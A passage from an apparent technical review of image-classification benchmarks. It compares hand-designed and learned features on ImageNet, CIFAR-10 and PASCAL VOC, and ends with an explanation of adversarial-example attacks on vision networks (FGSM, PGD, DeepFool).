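| 2017 | ImageNet, top-5 | SENet | 2.25% |
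| 2020 | CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 0.5% |
| 2022 | ImageNet, top-1 | CoCa, trained on labels and captions | 9.0% |

### Digits, traffic signs and PASCAL VOC

MNIST contains 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) used it to compare classifiers while developing a commercial system that read several million cheques a day. According to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the dataset's web page, straightening slanted digits beforehand cut the linear classifier's error from 12.0% to 8.4%. LeNet-5 reached 0.8% when its training set also included artificially distorted digits, and so did a support vector machine with curved boundaries trained on altered copies of the digits.

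Classical methods stayed close to deep networks on MNIST for years. By 2007 a nearest-neighbour classifier had reached an error rate of 0.52% using a hand-designed distance that allowed for bent and shifted strokes. A combination of deep networks reached 0.18% in 2018, which is 34 fewer errors in 10,000. By then researchers had tried so many methods and settings on the same test digits that a gap this small is weak evidence that one method is better than another. MNIST digits are centred, similar in size and on a blank background, so a method gains little from learning to handle clutter or changes of viewpoint.

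The German traffic sign contest of 2011 was harder. It had 43 kinds of sign and more than 50,000 images cropped from video recorded from a moving car, many of them blurred or badly lit. The committee of convolutional networks from IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, made about a seventh as many errors as the random forest (a vote among many decision trees) running on HOG. A year before AlexNet, the networks also beat the human volunteers, who had an average error of 1.16%, with 0.78% for the best individual. Road signs, however, are flat and standardised, with shapes and colours chosen to be easy to tell apart.

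PASCAL VOC, a contest that ran from 2005 to 2012, used ordinary photographs, which could contain several of its 20 classes at once. For each class, a program ranked the test images by how likely they were to contain it. Ranking every image that contains the class above all the others gives an average precision of 100%, and the overall score is the mean over classes. The 2012 winner, a system from the National University of Singapore built on hand-engineered features, scored 82.2%. VOC had only about 11,500 labelled training photographs, so in 2014 Maxime Oquab and colleagues reused a network that they had first trained on ImageNet. It scored 78.7% after training on 1,000 ImageNet classes. After training on 1,512, with the extra ones chosen to resemble VOC's, it scored 82.8%, just above the 2012 winner. Networks improved much more on earlier methods in VOC's detection task, which also requires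 locating each object. On the 2010 test images, the best earlier detector scored 40.4%, and R-CNN, which Ross Girshick and colleagues built on an AlexNet-style network, scored 53.7%.

### The ImageNet challenge, 2010 to 2017

Pipelines of the kind described in the previous section won the first two ImageNet challenges. The 2010 winner, from NEC, ran a support vector machine on SIFT and a texture feature. Xerox's research centre won in 2011 with compressed Fisher vectors. The best such system in 2012, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The organisers had changed some of the classes, so the two results are not exactly comparable, but progress with designed features had clearly slowed.

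AlexNet's best 2012 entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%. It averaged seven networks, two of which had also trained on ImageNet photographs from outside the contest's training set. An average of five networks trained only on the contest's data had an error of 16.4%, which is the fair figure to compare with the 26.2% of the best entry with designed features. A single network had an error of 18.2% on the validation images, so averaging explains little of the lead. The four best entries with designed features had errors between 26.2% and 29.6%, so the gap between the best of them and the five-network average is nearly three times the spread among them. Russakovsky and colleagues resampled the test images to measure how much the scores depended on the choice of images, and their 99.9% confidence intervals extend less than half a point either side of each score.

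This is strong evidence that AlexNet was more accurate than its rivals, but it doesn't explain why. AlexNet differed from them in its learned features, depth, training tricks and use of graphics processors, and separating the effects of these differences requires controlled comparisons.

In 2013, 24 teams entered the classification contest, more than in the previous three years combined, and most used convolutional networks. By 2014, almost all did. The winning error rate fell by a factor of 4.2 between 2010 and 2014, even though the number of training images stayed about the same. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the contest ended after 2017 because the error rate had fallen below 2.5%, leaving little improvement to measure.

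### The human error rate of 5.1%

By the end, the winning error was less than half the 5.1% that people usually quote as human error. That figure is one person's score, from a test of two people by Russakovsky and colleagues. Each person saw a photograph next to a list of all 1,000 classes, with 13 example images per class, and picked five classes. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute and had an error of 5.1%, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8% on the same images. The second practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8%.

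About 37% of the first annotator's errors were confusions between similar species or breeds, and another 24% occurred because the annotator had not realised that the correct class was on the list. GoogLeNet more often failed on small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and on photographs with colour filters.

In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues announced a network with a top-5 error of 4.94% and described it as surpassing human-level performance. The human figure of 5.1% was one person's error rate on 1,500 images. Its margin of error is about 1.1 points either way, so the two results are indistinguishable. The same group's residual networks achieved 3.57% later that year, which is a real difference from that person's score, though not necessarily from other people's.

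The scoring rule, which allows five guesses, also favours machines. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a program can list all five for any picture of a turtle without being able to tell them apart. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) allowed a single guess and counted it as right if it named anything in the picture. Three of the researchers spent months deciding which labels were valid for about 40,000 images. Then five of the researchers trained on the classes, with a 400-page guide to fine distinctions, and took the test on 1,000 images.

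The five people scored 91.9%, 94.7%, 96.2%, 95.7% and 97.3%. The best network of the time, which had been trained on a billion Instagram photographs, scored 95.5%, and an ordinary 50-layer residual network scored 84.2%. All five people did better than the networks of early 2015, when the claims of superhuman accuracy began. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored over 99% and the best network scored 95%. People made most of their mistakes on animals, particularly dog breeds.

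Three of the five people had helped decide the correct answers, which may have given them an advantage, although they waited six months before taking the test. Memory does not explain the highest score, which came from one of the two who had never seen the images. A fairer objection is that all five were experts on ImageNet's class list, and so hardly typical of people in general. Networks have also improved since then. In 2022, *When does dough become a bagel?* reported that the best models scored about 97% under this kind of scoring, level with the best of the five people. On inspection, nearly half of the models' remaining "mistakes" were valid answers, but human reviewers found 40% obviously wrong.

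### ImageNet and CIFAR-10 up to 2026

Researchers kept using ImageNet after the contest ended, mostly reporting top-1 accuracy on the validation images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best result on the public leaderboards was still CoCa's 91.0% from 2022. On CIFAR-10, the best network scored 99.37% in 2019, and the record is now 99.5%, or 50 errors in 10,000 images. These records are for clean images, on which the best networks trained to resist attacks score lower.

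Errors in the labels make further gains on ImageNet hard to interpret. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the validation images and found that recent models had improved much less on these than on the original labels. Some of the reported progress evidently came from models getting better at predicting how the original annotators had labelled the images.

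In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set with seven trained annotators, who could consult suggestions from AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. In 3.8% of the images they found nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, and in another 8.3% they found something else instead of the labelled object. A third of the images had more than one valid label. Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated in 2014 that only 0.3% of labels were wrong. Part of the gap probably arises because the new annotators redefined many classes and labelled only objects that stand out at first glance.

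The new labels hardly change the score of EVA-02, one of the strongest ImageNet specialists, which gets 91.33% with the old labels and 91.38% with the new, excluding images with no valid class. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, rises from 72.54% to 77.64%. On images that contain one labelled object and whose original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 gets 46.1% right and EVA-02 gets 35.6%, although EVA-02 is far ahead overall. A model trained on ImageNet's labels seems to learn some of the annotators' mistakes along with the classes, and the usual score counts those mistakes as correct.

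### New photographs, same kind of test

Years of tuning against the same test images could also have produced models that do well only on those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and had online workers check them. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from the same collection as the original. They ran classifiers from a decade of research on the old and new images.

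| System | Test | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | ImageNet, top-1 | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet, top-1 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Best network | ImageNet, top-1 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| Best network | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

"Random features" here means a linear classifier on the responses of about 256,000 untrained filters. It was the best method on CIFAR-10 before convolutional networks.

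Every system did worse on the new images, but the rankings hardly changed. Among the ImageNet systems, AlexNet stayed in 64th place and Fisher vectors in 65th, while the top network fell to third. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, but they should have lost the most if tuning to the old test images had produced the recent gains. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The progress on the leaderboards therefore carried over to new photographs of the same kind.

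Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would produce this pattern. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill *s*, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the new images are harder on average, every accuracy falls and the classifiers' ranking stays the same. The model also predicts that plotting Φ⁻¹ of the new accuracy against Φ⁻¹ of the old gives a straight line. The line through AlexNet and the best network gives about 25% for Fisher vectors on the new images, and the actual figure is 24.1%. By this measure, classifiers with designed features handled the new photographs about as well as those with learned features.

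The team had to write its own Fisher vector program because no public version matched the contest results, and the program's top-5 accuracy was 17 points below the published figure. The 35.1% therefore does not indicate how well Fisher vectors performed in 2012. The result shows only that one weak system of this type followed the same trend as the networks.

The difficulty of the new images depended a lot on how Recht's team used the workers' judgements to select them. The team recorded the share of workers who agreed that each photograph showed the class, and tried to match the main test set to the original on this measure. When the team instead chose the photographs with the highest agreement, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, rather than 11.8 points lower. As far as the team could tell, all the photographs in both versions had correct labels.

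Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers rated each photograph, so the measured agreement is noisy. A photograph that seven out of ten accept may have a true acceptance rate of 60% or 80%. For the new images, 60% is more likely, because the raw Flickr candidates were generally poorer than ImageNet's photographs. The new images therefore matched their classes less well than they appeared to. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Wrong labels may account for some of the unexplained part. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new images are mislabelled, though they assume that models behave the same way on both sets.

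The five people whom Shankar and colleagues tested also labelled 1,000 of the new photographs, and each scored within a point of their result on the old ones. The networks, including those trained on a thousand times more data, lost 5 to 8 points even with the more forgiving labels. The bias in the selection therefore explains how the harder photographs got in, but not why only the networks did worse on them. Recht's team also tested one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial perturbations. This training did not help, as the network's accuracy fell by almost exactly as much as the trend predicted.

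### Average and consistent accuracy

A leaderboard score is an average over images much like the training images, and it can be high even when results on some of them are very poor. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best 2012–2014 contest result for each ImageNet class. The mean accuracy was 94.6%, with 121 classes at 100% and the worst at 59.0%. Hooks and water bottles were among the hardest classes. An average is even less useful for predicting accuracy under attack. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier had high clean accuracy but a robust accuracy of zero.

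Current general-purpose models, which answer questions about images in words, show a smaller gap of the same kind even without an attacker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all, the average for the same five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% under the stricter rule.

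Some drop is inevitable because one error in 16 is enough to fail a group. If errors occurred independently at the top five's average rate, only about 60% of groups would pass. The actual figure is higher because a model tends to fail the same question repeatedly. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions it got wrong on only some tries.

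About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Only 58% of the questions include images, so visual errors are overrepresented. The 73% figure is approximate because another AI model classified the errors, though a second model's classification gave 72%. Longer reasoning helped little on visual questions. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low lowered its consistent accuracy by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones.

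The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because its makers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong. People working alone without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, fewer than the best models did on a single try. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following, the reverse of the models' order.

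The models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with wrong answers in 78 of 108 tries. The other three variants, which pose the same task with small changes, produced 11 failures in total.

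## Controlled comparisons of designed and learned features

To find out how much of AlexNet's lead came from learning the features, researchers have to change one part of a classifier and keep the rest the same.

### The same linear classifier on both kinds of feature

Chatfield and colleagues compared Fisher vectors with network features on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, which has about 10,000 photographs, 5,011 of them for training. They used the same kind of linear support vector machine for both, and put a lot of work into improving the Fisher vectors so that the older method would not do worse just because it had received less attention.

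| Features | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, 2011 version | 61.7% |
| + SIFT at more scales, with square roots | 63.7% |
| + better normalisation, position stored with each descriptor | 64.4% |
| + 512 Gaussians instead of 256 | 65.4% |
| + cropped and mirrored copies | 68.0% |
| Network (CNN-M), no copies | 77.0% |
| Network (CNN-M), cropped and mirrored copies | 79.9% |
| Network (CNN-S), copies and fine-tuning | 82.4% |

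Cropping each photograph at its centre and four corners, then mirroring each crop, produced ten images. This augmentation was routine for networks but unusual for Fisher vectors, so applying it only to the network would have overstated the network's lead. It helped both methods about equally, adding 2.7 points for Fisher vectors and 2.9 for the network. The network led by 11.6 points without augmentation and 11.9 with it.

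Colour explains a little more of the network's lead, because SIFT works on grey images, whereas the network could also learn from colour. Retrained on grey photographs, the network scored 77.0%, still nine points ahead. Its lead did not come from longer feature vectors either, since a version with only 128 outputs scored 78.6%, while the best Fisher vectors had about 84,000 entries. Appending Fisher vectors to the features of another strong network raised its score only from 80.10% to 80.14%, so they added almost no useful information.

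The last row adds fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an already trained network on the new dataset in small steps. Fine-tuning raised CNN-S's score from 79.7% to 82.4%.

However, the networks had already trained on about 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs, while the Fisher vector system had only VOC's 5,011. The experiment holds the classifier fixed but not the quantity of data, so it doesn't show how much of the 12 points comes from learning features and how much from the extra data. The scores for single classes suggest that the extra data mattered. Fisher vectors did about equally badly on dogs (56.6%) and chairs (54.7%). The network scored 85.9% on dogs but only 60.3% on chairs, and ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog but just a few kinds of chair. This is only a hint, since chairs may be harder for other reasons, such as being partly hidden by people sitting on them.

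### Equal data on ImageNet

*Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) lists ImageNet results that allow designed and learned features to be compared on the same photographs. Fisher vectors had reached a top-5 accuracy of 74.3% with a linear classifier and 78.4% with a classifier of several fully connected layers, like the last part of AlexNet. A standard reimplementation of AlexNet scored 79.1%.

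With the same data and similar final layers, AlexNet's learned features raised the score by less than one point. Most of the advantage over the older pipeline seems to have come from putting a deeper classifier on top, which corresponds to the "deep network on edge counts" in the table near the start. The deeper Fisher vector system dates from 2015, though, when people knew more about training such layers, so it doesn't show what anyone could have built in 2012. Later networks also did much better, with a 152-layer residual network scoring 94.1% on the same test.

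### Scattering networks

Researchers have built deep networks with some fixed parts to find out which parts need to be learned. The scattering transform, which Stéphane Mallat introduced in 2012, is a deep network whose filters all come from a formula. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works.

The filters are wavelets, which are short ripples that respond to edges and stripes of one width and direction. The values in each wavelet average to zero, so averaging its responses to ignore the stripes' exact position can cancel them out. For example, the simplest wavelet subtracts each pixel from the next, so a row of stripes with brightness 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 gives 10, −10, 10, −10, which averages to zero. If the network takes absolute values first, the average is 10, and it stays 10 when the stripes shift by one pixel.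 A scattering network therefore filters the image at every scale and direction, takes the absolute value of each response, and blurs the result.

The blurring loses detail, such as whether a texture is even or comes in clumps. So the network also runs a second set of wavelets over the sizes of the first responses before blurring them, then blurs the sizes of the second responses. With four scales, eight directions and three colours, the network produces 1,251 numbers, called channels, for each 16 by 16 pixel area of the photograph.

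Oyallon and colleagues then put learned layers on top. Zarka, Guth and Mallat later built a network that alternates fixed wavelets with learned layers throughout. The table gives top-5 accuracy on ImageNet from these studies.

| Fixed part | Part that learns from labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering | Linear classifier | 44.7% |
| Scattering | Fully connected layers | 65.3% |
| SIFT and Fisher vectors | Linear classifier | 74.3% |
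| SIFT and Fisher vectors | Fully connected layers | 78.4% |
| None | All of AlexNet | 79.1% |
| Scattering | Three channel-mixing layers, then fully connected layers | 79.6% |
| Scattering | Ten-layer residual network | 88.6% |
| None | All of an 18-layer residual network | 88.8% |
| Wavelets at every level | Channel mixing at every level, linear classifier | 89.3% |

Depth alone achieves little, since scattering networks stack several layers of filters but, with a linear classifier, do far worse than Fisher vectors, which have no such stack. The choice of fixed filters also matters. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that some scattering designs let a linear classifier separate only a few groupings of images while others allow many, depending mainly on how the filters' frequency ranges interact with the non-linear steps.

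The first layers of a network can be fixed in advance instead of learned, with almost no loss of accuracy. A network with ten learned layers on top of a scattering transform, which uses fixed wavelet filters, came within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of an 18-layer residual network with a similar number of parameters. This fits earlier observations that the first-layer filters of trained networks often look like wavelets.

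The last row is more surprising. In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020), every filter that compares neighbouring positions is a fixed wavelet. The learned layers only mix channels, computing new weighted sums of the responses at each position. In the paper's comparison, this network matched the 18-layer network, with an error of 10.7% against 10.9%. When the mixing was fixed too, the error was 54.1%. At this level of accuracy, the gain came from learning how to combine edges and textures, and learning the shapes of the spatial filters added nothing measurable.

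The design needs extra learned parameters, and matching an 18-layer network does not guarantee matching a 152-layer one. It is still trained end to end, with the gradient passing through every fixed layer to reach the mixing layers below, so it is much closer to a restricted deep network than to a hand-engineered pipeline.

In their 2019 experiment, Zarka and colleagues tried to reduce the learning to a single step. Their network learned a dictionary of 2,048 vectors and approximated the scattering output at each position by adding up as few of them as possible, about 4% on average. The error was about half the length of the original output vector, but accuracy rose from 65.3% to 81.0%. They concluded that the discarded part was mostly variation that doesn't help to tell the classes apart.

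This suggests why designed features fall behind on ImageNet. People can write down how an image changes when an object shifts, turns or bends slightly, and can build a wavelet network that tolerates those changes. Scattering does very well on handwritten digits and textures, where such changes account for most of the variation within a class. But nobody has a formula for how one chair differs from another or what background it may appear against, so a network has to learn this from labelled examples.

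How designed features compare with learned ones depends on labels as well as data. On CIFAR-10, Oyallon and colleagues reached 84.7% with scattering and a learned classifier, slightly above the 84.3% they listed for the best features a network had learned without labels. On ImageNet, features learned without labels were already ahead in 2018, reaching up to 34.7% top-1 accuracy with a linear classifier, against 17.4% for scattering.

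### Patches copied from the training images

Features can also come from the data without optimisation. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021) cut small square patches at random from the training images and used them as a dictionary. They first rescaled the patches so that the most common kinds of variation would not dominate the others. For every 6 by 6 patch of a new image, their method marks the 40% of dictionary patches most similar to it. It then averages the marks over parts of the image and passes the result to a linear classifier.

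With 10,000 patches, this method scored 85.6% on CIFAR-10, the same as the random-feature system described earlier, which needed about 256,000 filters. With 60,000 patches it scored 86.7%, but replacing the patches with random noise lowered the score to 78.6%. So the features have to resemble real images, but they don't have to be learned through training, at least in a single layer. When Thiry and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2,048 patches together with the classifier, accuracy changed by 0.1 points. Adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised the best result to 88.5%, close to the 89.1% they list for AlexNet.

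This doesn't carry over to ImageNet, where the best version had a top-5 accuracy of 62.1%, 17 points below AlexNet. Part of the shortfall may come from the small images (64 by 64 pixels) and the dictionary of only 2,048 patches, which the researchers chose to save computing. Still, the gap is a reason to be wary of drawing conclusions about feature learning from CIFAR-10, where methods that learn hardly any features can look nearly as good as a deep network.

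### BagNets: learned features without spatial arrangement

A deep network's advantage over a bag of visual words might be that it can use the arrangement of things in the picture. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this idea by changing a 50-layer residual network so that each of its final features depends on one small square of the image. The resulting network, called a BagNet, scores every square for every class, averages the scores over the image and picks the class with the highest average, so the arrangement of the squares doesn't affect the result.

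The BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% with squares of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture. Its accuracy was 80.5% with 17-pixel squares, slightly higher than AlexNet's, and 70.0% with 9-pixel squares. Brendel and Bethge report up to 75% for older bag-of-features systems and 90.1% for VGG-16, a popular network that sees the whole image. The 33-pixel BagNet therefore closes most of the gap between the older systems and VGG-16, although, like the older systems, it ignores how the parts of the image are arranged overall.

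Judging by the strongest squares for the tench, a large fish, the BagNets often recognised it by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Such clues are useful on ImageNet, but someone designing a fish detector would be unlikely to think of them.

Brendel and Bethge concluded that networks had improved on bags of features mostly through "better fine-tuning" and not through a different way of deciding. That seems right about how networks use the arrangement of image parts, at least for the networks of the time, though they also found that distant parts interact more in deeper and more accurate networks. But their conclusion understates the importance of the processing within each square, where a BagNet applies up to 50 learned layers. Thiry and colleagues compared their two-layer patch method with the 9-pixel BagNet, which scored eight points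 higher. Image resolution and patch size also differ between the two, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the extra layers add.

### Small datasets and cheap hardware

Designed features should help most when training examples are scarce. Oyallon and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a residual network and a similar network with a scattering transform in place of its first layers.

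| Training images | Network learns everything | Scattering, then learned layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.7% | 38.9% |
| 500 | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| 50,000 | 95.7% | 93.1% |

Scattering was clearly better with 100 or 500 images, where its fixed filters made up for missing examples. With 1,000 images the difference was within the margin of error. With the full training set the fixed filters became a limitation, and scattering scored 2.6 points lower.

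All of these networks started from random weights, whereas people with a small dataset now usually start with a network already trained on a larger one. On Caltech-101, which has 101 kinds of object plus a background class, scattering scored 62.8% and Chatfield's pre-trained CNN-S scored 87.8%, with 30 training photographs per class and a linear support vector machine. Designed features therefore have an advantage on small datasets only when there is no suitable network to reuse, which is more likely for unusual kinds of image than for photographs.

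Low-power hardware is the other case people often mention. O'Mahony, Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning vs. Traditional Computer Vision*, give the example of a conveyor belt carrying products painted red or blue. A network could learn to sort them, but a few lines of code that check the colour would also work and would run on a cheap microcontroller. They also suggest mixed systems, such as a security camera that finds moving objects with a simple method and runs a network only on that part of the picture. Their review offers sensible engineering advice but no controlled tests.

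Designed features can take longer to compute than learned ones. With cropped and mirrored copies of each image, Chatfield and colleagues needed about 120 seconds per image to compute their best Fisher vectors on one processor core, and 2.4 seconds for the CNN-M features. The network was also more accurate.

### Matching points for 3D reconstruction

SIFT has lasted longest in its original use, matching points between photographs. Programs that build 3D models from photographs depend on this matching. They use the matches to work out where each camera was, then adjust all the estimated camera positions and 3D points together to fit the photographs as closely as possible, a step called bundle adjustment.

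Learned methods now exist for almost every stage of 3D reconstruction. *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) lists eight learned detectors and descriptors that people have used in place of hand-designed ones, along with learned replacements for later steps. SuperGlue and LightGlue are networks that use the surrounding points to match features, while LoFTR matches images without first searching for distinctive points. *Feature-Optimized Vision for Adaptive 3D Scene Reconstruction* (2026) credits such systems with changing "the quality frontier".

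*Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (Meza, Oswald and Sattler, 2026) compared SIFT with five learned alternatives in the same reconstruction programs, using between 128 and 8,192 points per image. On 25 scenes with camera positions known to the millimetre, they counted how many cameras each method placed within 5 centimetres and 1 degree of their true position and orientation. SuperPoint, a learned method, was the best overall choice, with ALIKED, also learned, close behind in one of the two programs. But across their tests they found SIFT "surprisingly competitive", and some of the learned features failed to beat it. The learned features' main advantage was that they needed fewer points, which saves time in the later steps.

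The test favoured SIFT in one respect. The photographs overlapped well, with steady lighting and no sudden changes of viewpoint, and a formula for small changes of position and brightness should work best in those conditions. Some of the SIFT results also relied on LightGlue for matching, so they were not purely hand-engineered.

Meza and colleagues also tested networks that skip matching and estimate the cameras and the 3D shape in one pass. These were orders of magnitude faster than the classical programs but much less accurate. Using such a network for a first estimate, then correcting that estimate with local features and bundle adjustment, gave the best balance of speed and quality.

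## Attack experiments on deep networks

Learned features made deep networks more accurate on ordinary photographs, but not on photographs altered to mislead them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported this weakness in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* in December 2013, a little over a year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.

### The first experiments

Szegedy and colleagues took an image *x* and a wrong label *t*, and looked for the smallest change δ that would make the network return *t*:

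minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that f(x + δ) = t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here f(x + δ) is the network's label for the altered image, and the limits on the values keep it a valid picture. Because the label changes only in jumps, this form of the problem has no useful gradient. They therefore solved a smoother problem with the same limits:

minimise c‖δ‖₂ + J(x + δ, t).

J is the usual training loss, calculated as if *t* were the correct label, so it falls as the network becomes more confident in *t*. The constant *c* sets the penalty for larger changes. An optimisation program follows the gradient to a minimum, and runs with different values of *c* find the smallest change that still makes the network predict *t*.

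In "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013), Szegedy et al. searched for small changes to images that would make a network misclassify them. They tested several small MNIST networks, AlexNet, and a network with a billion connections that had learned mostly from unlabelled video frames, and they succeeded on every image they tried. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change was 0.058 for an MNIST network with two hidden layers, or about 15 grey levels per pixel. For AlexNet it was 0.0065, or less than 2 grey levels, which is too small for people to see. AlexNet labelled an altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich.

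To check whether these changes worked only because of accidents in one network's training, the team split MNIST's 60,000 training digits in half, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half, and trained a third on the second half. Digits altered to fool one network rarely fooled a network trained on the other half, which got 5% to 8% of them wrong, compared with 2% to 3% of ordinary digits. When the team enlarged the same changes to about 26 grey levels per pixel, these error rates rose to between 22% and 50%. The changes evidently exploit something that networks learn from any sample of the same kind of data. It was mostly the enlarged changes that transferred, and those are easy to see, although people often describe the result as if the tiny ones had.

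Random noise of the enlarged size caused errors on fewer than 3% of the digits, hardly more than with no noise. The attacks therefore prove that failures exist close to almost every image, but their success rate does not show how often a random disturbance would cause one. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how often such inputs occur. Random testing could not settle this, because even if a million random changes caused no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about three in a million (dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit with 95% confidence).

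### One step along the gradient

The 2013 method was slow because it solved an optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, called the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

In this formula, *x* is the original image, x′ is the altered one, *y* is the correct label and θ is the network's parameters. ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and ε is the L∞ budget. The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1. FGSM thus moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack succeeds if the network assigns any wrong label. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also describes a variant that uses the gradient itself instead of its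 sign, and so does not limit the change to any one pixel.

Suppose a classifier takes three pixels, with values 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60, and calculates the cat score minus the dog score as

s = 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.35.

For these pixels *s* is 0.45, which gives "cat" a probability of 61%. If the picture does show a cat, the gradient of the loss is (−1.56, 2.34, −0.78), and its signs are −1, +1 and −1. With ε = 0.05, about 13 grey levels, the new pixels are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.55. Now *s* is −0.15, the probability of "cat" is 46%, and the label is "dog". Moving every pixel up or down by 0.05 gives eight possible combinations, and this is the only one that changes the label.

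Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on networks built from maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. On MNIST, with a visible change of 64 grey levels (ε = 0.25), the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional version misclassified 87.15% of the altered images with ε = 0.1. This ε is not comparable with the usual 8/255, because the team first rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

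The best-known picture from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After FGSM changed the pixel values by the equivalent of one grey level, GoogLeNet labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. This single example doesn't show how often one step of this size succeeds.

### Many small steps

The gradient describes only how the loss changes close to the current image. In the three-pixel classifier its direction is the same everywhere, but in a deep network it changes as the image moves and ReLUs switch on or off. A stronger attack therefore takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

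xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the image after *t* steps and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. The projection, Π, moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02, the first pixel of the example would go from 0.50 to 0.48 and then to 0.46. The third step would take it to 0.44, so the projection moves it back to 0.45. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses this formula but starts from a random point within the budget. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made it the standard test in 2017.

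The extra steps make the attack succeed much more often. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked the 50-layer residual network ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with a budget of 16/255. FGSM's single step succeeded on 49.2% of them, while ten smaller steps starting from the original image succeeded on 99.6%.

### Searching for the smallest change

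FGSM and PGD use a fixed budget. Minimum-distance attacks instead look for the smallest change that causes an error, as the 2013 method did. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with the linear case, which has an exact answer. If the score is s = w·x + b, the shortest route to the boundary between the two classes is

δ = −(s/‖w‖²) w.

In the three-pixel example, *w* is (4, −6, 2) and ‖w‖² is 56, so δ is about (−0.032, 0.048, −0.016), with a length of 0.060. Moving all three pixels by the same amount would require 0.0375 each, for a greater length of 0.065, because the shortest route moves each pixel in proportion to its effect on the score.

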